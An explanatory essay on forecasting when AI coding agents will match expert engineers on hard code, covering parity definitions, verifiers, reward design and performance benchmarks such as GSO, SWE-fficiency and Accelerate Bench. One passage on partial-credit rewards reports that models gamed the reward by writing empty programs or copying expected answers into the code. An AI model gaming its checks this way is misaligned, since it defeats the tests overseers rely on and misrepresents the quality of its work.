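# Forecasting when AI will match expert engineers on rare, novel and performance-critical code

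## What it would mean to match an expert engineer

Software engineers now leave much of their routine coding to AI systems. Forecasters disagree about when these systems will match the best human specialists on the hardest code. This includes code that must handle rare inputs, code for new or unusual chips, code that has to run very fast, and code for problems that nobody has solved before. It is a small part of all software, but a lot of money depends on it. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up AI models, notes that a small set of routines accounts for most of a large model's running time.

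An AI system reaches parity when it does as well as expert engineers on a specified set of tasks, within specified limits on time, cost and reliability. Forecasts often leave out these limits, and at least some of the disagreement about dates arises because people have different tasks, experts or limits in mind.

### Four kinds of hard code

An edge case is a rare input or condition on which otherwise working code fails. Binary search, for example, finds an entry in a sorted list by checking the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Most programmers compute the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. In Java an ordinary integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, just over two billion, so on a list of about a billion entries the sum can pass the limit and wrap round to a negative number, which crashes the program. Bloch (2006), in *Extra,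 Extra*, reported that the version he wrote for Java's standard library contained this bug for about nine years, and that Jon Bentley had published code with the same bug in a textbook, along with a proof of correctness. Computing the middle as low + (high − low)/2 fixes the bug.

An expert checks how large every intermediate value can get, while a routine programmer only tests the code on lists of ordinary size. But experts miss edge cases too, as Bloch and Bentley did when they overlooked integer overflow in binary search. AI can therefore match experts on edge cases without writing bug-free code, as long as it leaves no more bugs than they do.

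Tracing an edge case after it has caused damage is a separate skill. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a compiler fault that corrupted the choice of the next word in some of its models' answers in 2025. The fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and only intermittently, depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. An older workaround had hidden it. The engineers reduced the problem to a small program that failed on the accelerator but ran correctly on an ordinary processor. They then replaced the faulty approximate operation with an exact one, accepting a slight loss of speed.

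Performance-critical code consists mostly of kernels, small routines that each run one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU) or other accelerator. Engineers tune them for speed. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 kernel tasks with expert solutions. One task comes from Muon, a method for training neural networks. The kernel takes a wide matrix X of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers and updates it five times. Each update multiplies X by its transpose to get a smaller square matrix R, builds another square matrix P from R, and replaces X with PX. Each update therefore needs two large multiplications, for a total of ten.

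A routine programmer tries to make the ten multiplications faster, while the expert notices that X becomes P₁P₀X after two steps, so the program can multiply the small matrices together before applying them to the large matrix X. The program can also update R without X, by computing PRPᵀ. X is then needed in only four multiplications: one at the start, two at a restart after the second step that keeps rounding errors in check, and one at the end. The expert begins low-level tuning only after this redesign, for instance by computing just one triangle of each symmetric product.

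New hardware can undo such work. Each processing unit in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips performs 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as in the previous Hopper generation, but still only 16 exponentials. Attention, the central operation of a language model, needs both. By the formulas in *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), a typical block of attention takes 1,024 cycles of multiplication and 1,024 of exponentials on Blackwell. At Hopper's rates the multiplication would have taken 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could have finished while it was still running. After identifying the exponentials as a bottleneck, the team computed some of them as polynomials on less busy circuits, and the resulting code ran up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, found that the leading Hopper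 kernel did not run on Blackwell at all, because NVIDIA had replaced the matrix instructions it relied on. A routine programmer, unable to port that kernel, would have had to wait for NVIDIA to supply a new one.

The best example for novel problems is a hiring test described by Hume in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Anthropic's performance engineering team kept having to replace its take-home exam because each new Claude model solved it. Hume first tried a tricky data-transposition problem from his own work. Claude Opus 4.5 solved it when given a longer thinking budget, which Hume attributes to training data, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with the same problem. He then wrote puzzles for an imaginary machine with a tiny instruction set, modeled on programming games where a solver may have to store information in the program's current position because there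 is nowhere else to put it. Opus 4.5 failed, and even colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume beat it. An expert facing such a puzzle reasons from first principles and builds the debugging tools that Hume deliberately left out. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and it is unclear how long such problems will stay novel.

### Agents, harnesses, verifiers and baselines

The AI systems considered here are coding agents, which are language models that use tools to edit, run and test code in a loop. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and loop is called the harness. For kernels, the loop can be simple. *AutoKernel* copies what its designers take to be the human expert's routine, which is to write a candidate, time it and keep it only if it is faster.

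As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, any test of an agent measures the model and the harness together. In the earlier version of Hume's exam, the task was to write the fastest possible program for a simulated chip, measured in clock cycles. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, got different results depending on the harness and the time it was given. It reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session. In a harness built to use more test-time compute (computing spent while a model works on a task, rather than during training), it reached 1,579 after two hours and 1,487 after eleven and a half. With an improved harness and many more hours, it reached 1,363.

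A claim that AI matches expert engineers has to state whether people helped the AI. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest in which fully autonomous agents produced slower kernels than agents with human help.

A verifier is a program that checks whether a solution is correct or fast enough. The agent's loop keeps any solution that passes, so it depends on the verifier. A verifier that tested binary search only on short lists would have missed Bloch's bug.

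To judge speed, the verifier also needs a baseline, which is the program or human result it compares the new program with. Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new program's, so going from 12 milliseconds to 4 is a speedup of 3. That figure applies only to the code that was timed. *AutoKernel* calculates that a speedup of 1.5 on a kernel that takes 60% of a program's running time makes the whole program 1.25 times as fast.

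The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict on an AI model's code. Li and colleagues scored kernels by their speed relative to the first correct attempt of an AI model, Fable-5. Plain PyTorch code scored 0.056, Claude Opus 4.8 working without expert guidance scored 1.38, and the expert kernels scored 2.33. The Opus kernels were therefore about 25 times as fast as the plain code and 1.4 times as fast as Fable-5's, but only 0.6 times as fast as the experts'. GPT-6-Astra scored 2.68, beating the expert kernels by 15%. However, the expert kernels came from existing software libraries, and nobody asked the experts to try again under the benchmark's conditions.

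A much stricter standard is the speed-of-light bound, the shortest running time the hardware physically allows. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) measured six leading agents against a hardware limit of this sort, on operations from production systems, and they reached at most about 10% of it. Judging how close the agents are to parity with expert engineers would also require a figure for human-written kernels on the same operations.

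### What counts as a match

The date when AI matches expert engineers can shift by months or years depending on the time limit alone, even on a single exam. In May 2025 Hume tested Claude Opus 4 on the exam, and it beat almost all the human applicants within the four-hour limit. Some months later, Opus 4.5 equalled the best human score under a two-hour limit. When Hume published the results, the fastest human solution with no time limit was still well ahead of Claude's.

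Even the two-hour tie needs qualifying. The best human had relied heavily on Claude 4. In the ordinary session, Opus 4.5 stopped at what looked like a memory limit and found a way around it only after Hume told it what cycle count was possible. Later runs in the harness confirmed that the model could beat the two-hour human scores.

When comparing an AI with expert engineers, what each started with matters as much as how long each took. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an agent work on attention kernels for Blackwell GPUs for seven days without human intervention. Its kernels beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5% and NVIDIA's library by up to 3.5%, while the human engineers had needed months for theirs. But the agent could consult FlashAttention-4's source code, so it could build on what the experts had learned in those months.

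Whether a model matches expert engineers depends on which experts it is compared with. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with 48 people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. On one of the two programs, the ten best people averaged 5.5 points out of seven, and the 28 in the middle averaged 3.3. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, averaged 3.4, about the same as the middle group and far below the top one. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.0, above both groups.

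Matching an expert on cost is a separate test, and the AI system's cost should include its failed attempts and the wages of whoever checks the output. Matching an expert on reliability is another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of its measures is consistency, calculated as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over several runs of the same task. A task the agent passes half the time scores 0, but a task it always fails scores 1, the same as one it always passes, so consistency has to be read alongside accuracy. The paper also measures robustness, which is whether performance holds up when a tool times out or the user words the request differently.

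The number of attempts matters too. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. With independent attempts that each succeed 70% of the time, pass@3 is about 97% and pass^3 is about 34%.

A hypothetical example can be used to compare these definitions. A kernel takes 12 milliseconds to run. Ten expert engineers each get one eight-hour day to speed it up, at $1,200 a day, and all ten deliver correct code. The median expert reaches 6 milliseconds and the best reaches 4 milliseconds. Given three more weeks, the best expert reaches 3 milliseconds. An AI system makes ten separate eight-hour attempts at $100 each. Six produce a correct kernel that runs in 5 milliseconds, and one produces a correct kernel that runs in 3.75 milliseconds. The other three fail on an unusual matrix size. Running the AI system for longer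 brings no further improvement.

| Definition of parity | Experts | AI system | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single attempt against the median expert, equal time | 2.0× | 2.4× | Yes |
| Best of ten attempts against the best expert, equal time per attempt | 3.0× | 3.2× | Yes |
| Cost of one correct kernel at 2.0× or better | at least $1,200 | about $143 | Yes |
| Typical single attempt against the best expert, equal time | 3.0× | 2.4× | No |
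| Best result with unlimited time | 4.0× | 3.2× | No |
| Share of attempts that give correct code | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | No |

Two of the passes depend on the verifier. If it never tests the unusual matrix size, the three broken kernels will seem as good as the rest, and the one chosen as the best of the ten may be broken. The system matches an expert engineer for a company that can test thoroughly and run the job overnight, but not for one that needs a correct kernel on the first attempt.

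### What makes a forecast checkable

To be checkable, a forecast needs a task set, a comparison group, a threshold and a date. "AI will match expert programmers by 2028" has only the date. A checkable version might be that by the end of 2027 an AI system, with one eight-hour attempt per task and no human help, will equal the median speedup of ten experienced kernel engineers on 30 unpublished kernels, with correct output on every one. The threshold could also be a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

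Doria and colleagues illustrate the first three parts. Their task set was two small programs with a seven-point marking scheme. The comparison group was the ten people with the most points per unit of time on each program, and the threshold required the data to rule out a shortfall of more than one point. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and on average finished between four and seven times as fast as those people. Two compact programs are a small sample and one point in seven is a generous margin, but these choices are specific enough for readers to say exactly where they disagree.

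The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader of the project's blog objected that this decision is purely hypothetical.

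## Why rare and novel tasks might lag behind the average

AI systems have improved quickly at ordinary code, but they may improve more slowly at the hardest code. Rare code offers few examples to learn from, some hard code is difficult to check automatically, and some depends on facts that only a system's own engineers know. These explanations imply different orders in which AI will match experts on the four kinds of hard code, so later evidence can distinguish between them.

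### Scarce data

A language model learns to program mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of code, and it learns common patterns far better than rare ones. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi et al., 2025) reports that ten of the 619 languages in the largest public collection make up over 90% of it. GPU kernels are especially rare. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) compares the collection's 96 million Python samples with 18,162 examples in a public kernel dataset. Companies keep most of their best kernels private. Compilers can generate more examples, but a model can't learn to outperform a compiler by imitating its output.

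If data matters this much, scores should drop as languages get rarer. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard tasks into nine languages. Four fairly old models, including GPT-4o, solved 59–89% of the tasks in Java and Python, 27–84% in less common languages such as R and Lua, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are both quite new. Further training on the little public code available in the two new languages raised scores to about 15%, and a refinement of the method raised them above 25%.

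*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models on five deliberately strange languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model scored above about 11% in any of these languages, even with full documentation in the prompt. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the best score was higher on Befunge-98, which has 86 public repositories, than on Brainfuck, which has 2,028.

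The same research group later published the strongest evidence against its earlier result. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let agents edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 had solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from documentation alone. As an agent, it solved 98.8% (79 problems), mostly by writing Python programs that printed Brainfuck programs. When the researchers banned this method, it solved 29.

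Weaker agents gained much less from the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved four of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and a written explanation of the trick didn't help it. With a library of ready-made Python helpers it solved seven, while the same library raised the stronger Sonnet 4.6's score from 12 to 64.

So general skill can transfer to an unfamiliar language, at least when a strong agent can run its code. Documentation helped little without that feedback. But the problems were ordinary, such as sorting numbers, and the agents already knew how to solve them in Python. The result weakens the scarce-data argument about unusual languages, and perhaps unusual chips, much more than it weakens the argument about problems that nobody has solved.

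### Checkable feedback

AI could still match experts early on rare code if a verifier can score it. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the better a task meets five conditions, the easier it is to train AI to do it: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passed or failed. A kernel task meets all five, because a program can compare the kernel's output with a reference and measure how fast the kernel runs.

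The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the trainer strengthens whatever earned a high score. In the version that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues use, the model writes 32 programs for the same problem. A verifier compiles each one, runs it on test inputs and compares the output with the right answers. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. The trainer then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

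advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 32 programs pass, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each passing program has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failing one about −0.4. The trainer makes the model more likely to write programs like the four that passed, then moves on to other problems. A single training run can test 150,000 programs.

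The method suits rare code because nobody has to write example solutions. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used one verifier for five less common languages, including Fortran and OCaml, and they needed only a short configuration file to add a language.

The method needs some successes to start from. If all 32 programs fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The success rate can be very low, though. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that 0.09% was enough. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, about one group of 32 programs in 35 would contain a success. On a problem far beyond the model's ability, there may be no successes.

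One remedy is partial credit. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which covers kernels for AMD's chips, gives 0.4 points for code that compiles, another 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 for speed. But partial credit can encourage models to cheat. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried rewarding programs that ran without errors, or that passed only the public tests, models tended to write empty programs or copy the expected answers into the code.

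Training a model to write fast code requires a reward that rises with speed. Tehrani and colleagues use a reward of 0 for an incorrect kernel and 1/(1 + e^−(s − 0.8)) for a correct one, where s is its speedup over code from PyTorch's compiler. A kernel as fast as the compiler's code gets 0.55, one twice as fast gets 0.77 and one three times as fast gets 0.90. Training GPT-5 this way raised the share of correct first attempts from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat the compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. When the trained model was used in a full agent, it beat the compiler on 72.9% of problems, which suggests that a lot of the speed comes from the agent's search while it works on a problem.

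A good verifier doesn't guarantee progress. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a strict verifier and two attempts to train models against it. A model that only chose settings for an existing kernel made it 1.167 times as fast as the default, but a model that wrote kernel code never exceeded 0.183 times the baseline's speed.

On unusual hardware, somebody first has to build the verifier and gather enough examples to start training. Engineers at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads did both for their own GPUs. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu et al., 2026) reports that early models scored close to zero on several basic operations. The team generated large numbers of practice tasks and solutions and filtered them with an automatic checker before starting reinforcement learning. The resulting model outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 on the company's version of a standard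 kernel benchmark. A chipmaker has an obvious reason to pay for this work, but there may be nobody willing to do so for an old or obscure chip.

### Large tasks that are easy to check

Checks that are easy to run also help an agent after training, while it works. Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which describes the state of AI software engineering (SWE) in March 2026. The agent writes its own test suite, then repeatedly changes its program and reruns the tests until its budget runs out. A bad decision does limited damage because the agent can keep finding and fixing its mistakes.

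Greenblatt had AI agents work on two software projects that would each take people between three and 30 years of labor. The agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. One of the resulting programs came close to beating an established commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two on instructions and sometimes had to push the agents to continue. The post doesn't name the projects, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

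Based on this and similar demonstrations, Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon at a 50% success rate was between a month and several years on tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as the horizon on tasks collected by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt had expected it to be four times as long. The horizon at a 90% success rate was much shorter.

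The need for new ideas matters a lot for expert-level speed. When Greenblatt asked agents to improve something from AI research that people had already optimized well, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They mostly tweaked what was there and were poor at finding better ideas. The best kernels are also well optimized already, and the expert solution to the Muon task began with a redesign of the algorithm. An agent may therefore get most of the way to an expert kernel by testing and tweaking, then stall.

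Tests that an agent writes for itself will also miss any edge case the agent overlooked when writing the code. Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write tests, but this helps only if they don't all overlook the same case.

### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI has made rapid progress on verifiable tasks, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones, where no automatic test can determine whether an answer is good.

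Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each of the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors graded the results at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help but showed poor judgment. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, answered criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of the model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions in a different harness, failed in similar ways.

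This is good evidence of a gap, although it rests on two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. METR also found models weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues measured only one side of the gap at one time, and showing that it is growing would require measuring both sides at two times.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) disputes the growth of this lag. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that skills carry over from checkable work to less checkable work, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on the latter. One example is a benchmark that compares models' ratings of philosophical arguments with experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will equal the experts in the first half of 2028. But ratings are easier to score than new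 arguments, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about problems that need a new idea.

Much hard code can still be checked. For example, according to a post on AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, making AI systems faster and more efficient is verifiable work, and progress on it has been rapid.

### Hidden context

A task description may also leave out something the engineer needs to know. Suppose a bank's payment program skips every record with a blank country field. A longtime engineer knows that these records come from an old branch system that sends each payment twice. An agent tidying up the code doesn't know this, so it deletes the rule as pointless. The bank then pays some people twice, even though the tests still pass, because whoever wrote them didn't think to include a duplicate payment.

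More public code wouldn't prevent this mistake, and neither would training against a verifier that lacks the same fact. There is little direct evidence of how often it happens. Redwood Research's post estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Missing context could explain the gap, but so could messier tasks.

An agent can recover some of the context from documentation, old bug reports and the code's history, or by asking someone, but it can't look up a fact that nobody wrote down. An expert who joined the bank last week doesn't know about the branch system either. Hidden context therefore delays parity with a system's own engineers much more than it delays parity with equally skilled outsiders.

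### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Reaches parity first | Reaches parity last |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Edge cases in widely used languages | Novel problems |
| Checkable feedback | Performance-critical code | Novel problems with no way to score partial progress |
| Hidden context | Novel problems whose rules are fully written down | Edge cases in old, poorly documented systems |

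Greenblatt and Kapoor and colleagues both expect roughly the checkable-feedback order. Todd does too, but with a short delay before the last tasks.

If lack of data is the main obstacle, AI should be late to match experts at writing code for unusual hardware. If feedback matters more, AI should match them soon after a chip has a working compiler and verifier. Hidden context would delay this for any chip whose manufacturer hasn't published how it behaves.

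Claude Opus 4.5 failed on puzzles like those in Anthropic's hiring test, which state all their rules but have few examples to learn from. This suggests that scarce data, rather than hidden context, causes the lag. Performance-critical code can help show whether scarce data matters more than checkable feedback. Few good kernels are public, which should delay parity with experts, but models can get feedback on any kernel by timing it for a few seconds, which should speed up their progress.

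## Benchmarks that measure how fast the code runs

Timing a program takes seconds, so researchers have built many benchmarks for performance-critical code. Comparing an agent with an expert engineer is harder. In some benchmarks, the target is a speedup that a human engineer achieved, but that engineer may have stopped well short of the fastest possible version. Others let agents speed up a program as much as they can, but include no human result for comparison.

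### How a speed benchmark works

A task needs a working program and a workload, the job the program has to do faster, such as simulating the air around a wing. After an agent edits the program, a verifier checks that the new version still produces the right output and times it against the old one. A scoring rule then turns the running times into a grade.

*GSO*, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues, draws 102 tasks from the histories of ten open-source projects. Each task starts from the code as it was just before a commit (a saved change) in which an expert made something faster. The agent gets this older code and a script that runs the slow part. The engineer's change is the reference patch, and its speedup is the target. In one task, the image library Pillow counted the frames in a TIFF file by loading them one after another. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, made the code follow the links between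 frames without decoding the frames, which made the count about 4.2 times as fast.

According to Epoch AI's *GSO*, an attempt succeeds if it reaches at least 95% of the human speedup. If the engineer made the code four times as fast, the agent has to make it at least 3.8 times as fast. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. Two of the agent's attempts at GSO tasks count equally as failures, although one produced a patch just below the 95% threshold and the other ran out of budget before submitting anything.

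A program's running time varies from run to run, partly because other work on the machine competes for the processor and memory. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited GSO and two similar benchmarks, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, and describe how each deals with this variation. SWE-Perf's designers timed each version of the code 20 times, removed outliers, and accepted a task only if a statistical test supported a gain of more than 5%.

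### Matching an engineer's commit

SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine projects and gives partial credit. For each task, the scoring rule divides the agent's speedup by the engineer's. A ratio of 1 is a match, and a patch that fails the tests counts as unchanged code. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios r over N tasks:

score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001.

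A harmonic mean gives very low ratios a lot of weight. Suppose an agent matches the engineer on 497 tasks and fails on one where the engineer made the code 1,000 times as fast. The failed task adds 1,000 to the denominator and the other 497 add 1 each, so the score is 498/1,497, or 0.33. The same agent would score 99.8% under GSO's rule. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225, but a single task made up a third of its denominator, and it would have scored about 0.34 without that task.

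Chen and colleagues collected the public scores of individual agents up to April 30, 2026. All of the agents used the same harness, OpenHands. Five of the eight models that appear on both leaderboards are shown here:

| Model | GSO: tasks at 95% of the human speedup or better | SWE-fficiency: official score | SWE-fficiency: tasks where the agent's code was faster than the engineer's |
|---|---|---|---|
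| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 0.155 | 258 of 498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 0.148 | 259 of 498 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 0.225 | 212 of 498 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0.102 | 235 of 498 |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 0.157 | 228 of 498 |

Opus 4.6 wrote faster code than the engineer on more than half of the SWE-fficiency tasks but scored only 0.155. Its median ratio was 1.006, so some of those wins are probably ties within timing noise.

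GSO and SWE-fficiency rank nine of the 28 pairs of models in opposite orders. GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass mark to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of disagreements fell to six, so some of the difference comes from the scoring rule and the rest from the tasks. When they kept SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean but limited how much one bad task could lower the score, Opus 4.6 moved from third to first.

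Scores on GSO have risen quickly. The best model scored less than 5% when the benchmark came out in 2025, and GSO later reported that Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%. LLM Stats lists a newer SWE-fficiency score of 0.348, for MiniMax M3 in June 2026. SWE-Perf had no comparable public results when Chen and colleagues collected their data. The newest of these scores date from the first half of 2026, and Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.6 several times since, so current agents probably do better.

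### Whether the human patches are good targets

Matching a reference patch means little if that patch doesn't make the code much faster. Chen and colleagues reran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, then applied each benchmark's own rule for selecting tasks. GSO's rule normally requires the patch to make every test script at least 1.2 times as fast. SWE-fficiency's rule requires the time saved to be more than twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running time.

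| Benchmark | Tasks | Patch beat the original code in every rerun | Patch met the benchmark's own rule in every rerun | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

SWE-Perf's timings were less noisy than the other two benchmarks', but the typical human patch saves almost no time on the tests provided, so an agent could match most of these patches' speedups without changing the code. The patches may save so little because SWE-Perf uses the projects' existing unit tests, which may hardly run the code that the engineer improved.

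GSO's reference patches nearly always make the code faster, but the size of the speedup varies between machines and test scripts. An agent has to reach 95% of that speedup to pass a task, so it may pass on one machine and fail on another. SWE-fficiency is the most reliable of the three benchmarks, though its official score is the hardest to interpret.

Chen and colleagues then compared ten public submissions with the human patches on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed the audit. On 384 of those tasks (85%), at least one submission matched or beat the human patch.

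The figure comes from picking the best of ten results on each task after seeing all of them, so it isn't the success rate of any one agent. If ten agents each succeeded on 17.5% of tasks, independently of one another, at least one would succeed on about 85% of tasks. Real agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, and most of these agents did much better than 17.5% on SWE-fficiency, but the example shows how far a best-of-ten rate can exceed a single agent's rate.

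The pooled figure still matters to a company that can run ten agents and test all their patches thoroughly. Testing is essential because, on the 66 tasks where no submission matched the engineer, 160 of the 660 attempts failed the tests or other validation.

Agents wrote at least one correct patch for each of those 66 tasks, and for all but one they wrote a patch that improved on the original code. The median best patch reached 85% of the engineer's speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. In 32 cases the agent used the same general kind of optimization as the engineer but didn't take it as far. This fits Greenblatt's observation that agents make progress by tweaking and are poor at finding better ideas, although here the agents often had the right idea.

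Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would fall short of parity with expert engineers. A reference patch is whatever an engineer decided to merge, which may not be the fastest code they could have written. Anthropic's hiring test, by contrast, gives applicants a fixed number of hours and tells them that only speed matters. The engineer who wrote the patch also had to notice that the code was slow, while the agent gets a script that runs the slow part. Because the patches are public, a model may also have seen some of them in training.

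### Speeding up a program without a human target

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 32 tasks based on applications and themes from supercomputing competitions, mostly for students. They include weather models, genome assembly and molecular simulations, and all run on CPUs. The benchmark does not use human patches. The agent has eight hours and can change the algorithm, libraries and compiler settings as long as the program still does the required computation.

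During those eight hours the agent can run a public test any number of times, usually on two inputs. Afterwards a private verifier rebuilds the program and runs it on about four held-out inputs, which the agent hasn't seen and which are often larger. The verifier also checks that the program does all of its work. In a simulation of air flowing past a wing, for instance, the program has to complete 250 iterations and save five full snapshots of the flow.

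The reward for each task is the share of running time that the agent saves:

r = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)

B is the running time of the supplied program and T is the running time of the agent's version. C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the agent cuts the running time from 60 seconds to 30 and the output is correct, the 2× speedup earns a reward of 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. A 10× speedup earns 0.9 and a 100× speedup earns 0.99. A correct program that is slower than the original earns 0. The final score is the average over the 32 tasks.

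Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents in November 2026, with one scored run per task. Scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. These are seven of the agents:

| Agent | Score | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks at 2× or better | Tasks at 10× or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83× | 23 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94× | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42× | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40× | 17 | 3 |
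| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47× | 13 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 2.13× | 11 | 3 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.76× | 9 | 3 |

Which of the two Claude models ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. If all 32 original programs took equally long, Sonnet 5.5's versions would finish the whole set in about a third of the time. Opus 5.5 has the higher geometric mean, even though three of its runs count as failures because Anthropic's safety filters stopped them. It scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

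The agents differ much more in how much they speed up the code than in whether their code is correct. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, and GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on every task but scored only 37.9%. The agents other than the two Claude models produced 412 correct programs, 125 of which ran less than 1.25 times as fast as the original.

The baseline is the supplied program, which is not an expert's best version, and some supplied programs were much better tuned than others. Hy3, the weakest agent, reached a 10× speedup on as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra did. Speedups that large probably depend more on how much room for improvement the original program left than on the agent's skill. The scoring uses neither an expert's solution nor a speed-of-light bound, so a score of 67.4% could be well above or well below what an expert would get in eight hours.

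A task that involves solving a large system of equations is a partial exception. Liu and colleagues wrote their own fast solver for it, which ran 21 to 22 times as fast as the supplied program. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the weaker agents, wrote a program that ran about 26 times as fast as the supplied one. But the team doesn't present its solver as the best an expert could do, and the comparison covers only one task.

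### Changes that only work together

Liu and colleagues also applied a fixed recipe of standard compiler and thread settings, without changing the code, to see how much of the agents' gains came from simple settings. The recipe scored 3.85%. It exceeded a 1.25× speedup on only one program, the molecular simulator GROMACS, where it reached 2.23×. GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at GROMACS reached between 2.18× and 2.21×, so up to eight hours of work on that task gained nothing over the right settings alone. On most of the other tasks, the gains came from changing the code.

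Settings can also make a good program slow. One agent's GROMACS submission kept the original source code and changed only the settings. The team reran it in four ways. It ran at 0.29 times the baseline's speed with one thread and no vector instructions (which process several numbers at once), 0.71 times with vector instructions alone, 0.99 times with four threads alone, and 2.12 times with both.

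Changes to the code can depend on each other even more strongly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made two important changes to QiboTN, a program that simulates quantum circuits. One sent more circuits to a fast, exact simulator. The other delayed loading some large software libraries until the program needed them. Liu and colleagues switched each change on and off:

| Fast simulator for more circuits | Delayed loading | Running time |
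|---|---|---|
| No | No | 77 seconds |
| Yes | No | 51 seconds |
| No | Yes | 76 seconds |
| Yes | Yes | 8 seconds |

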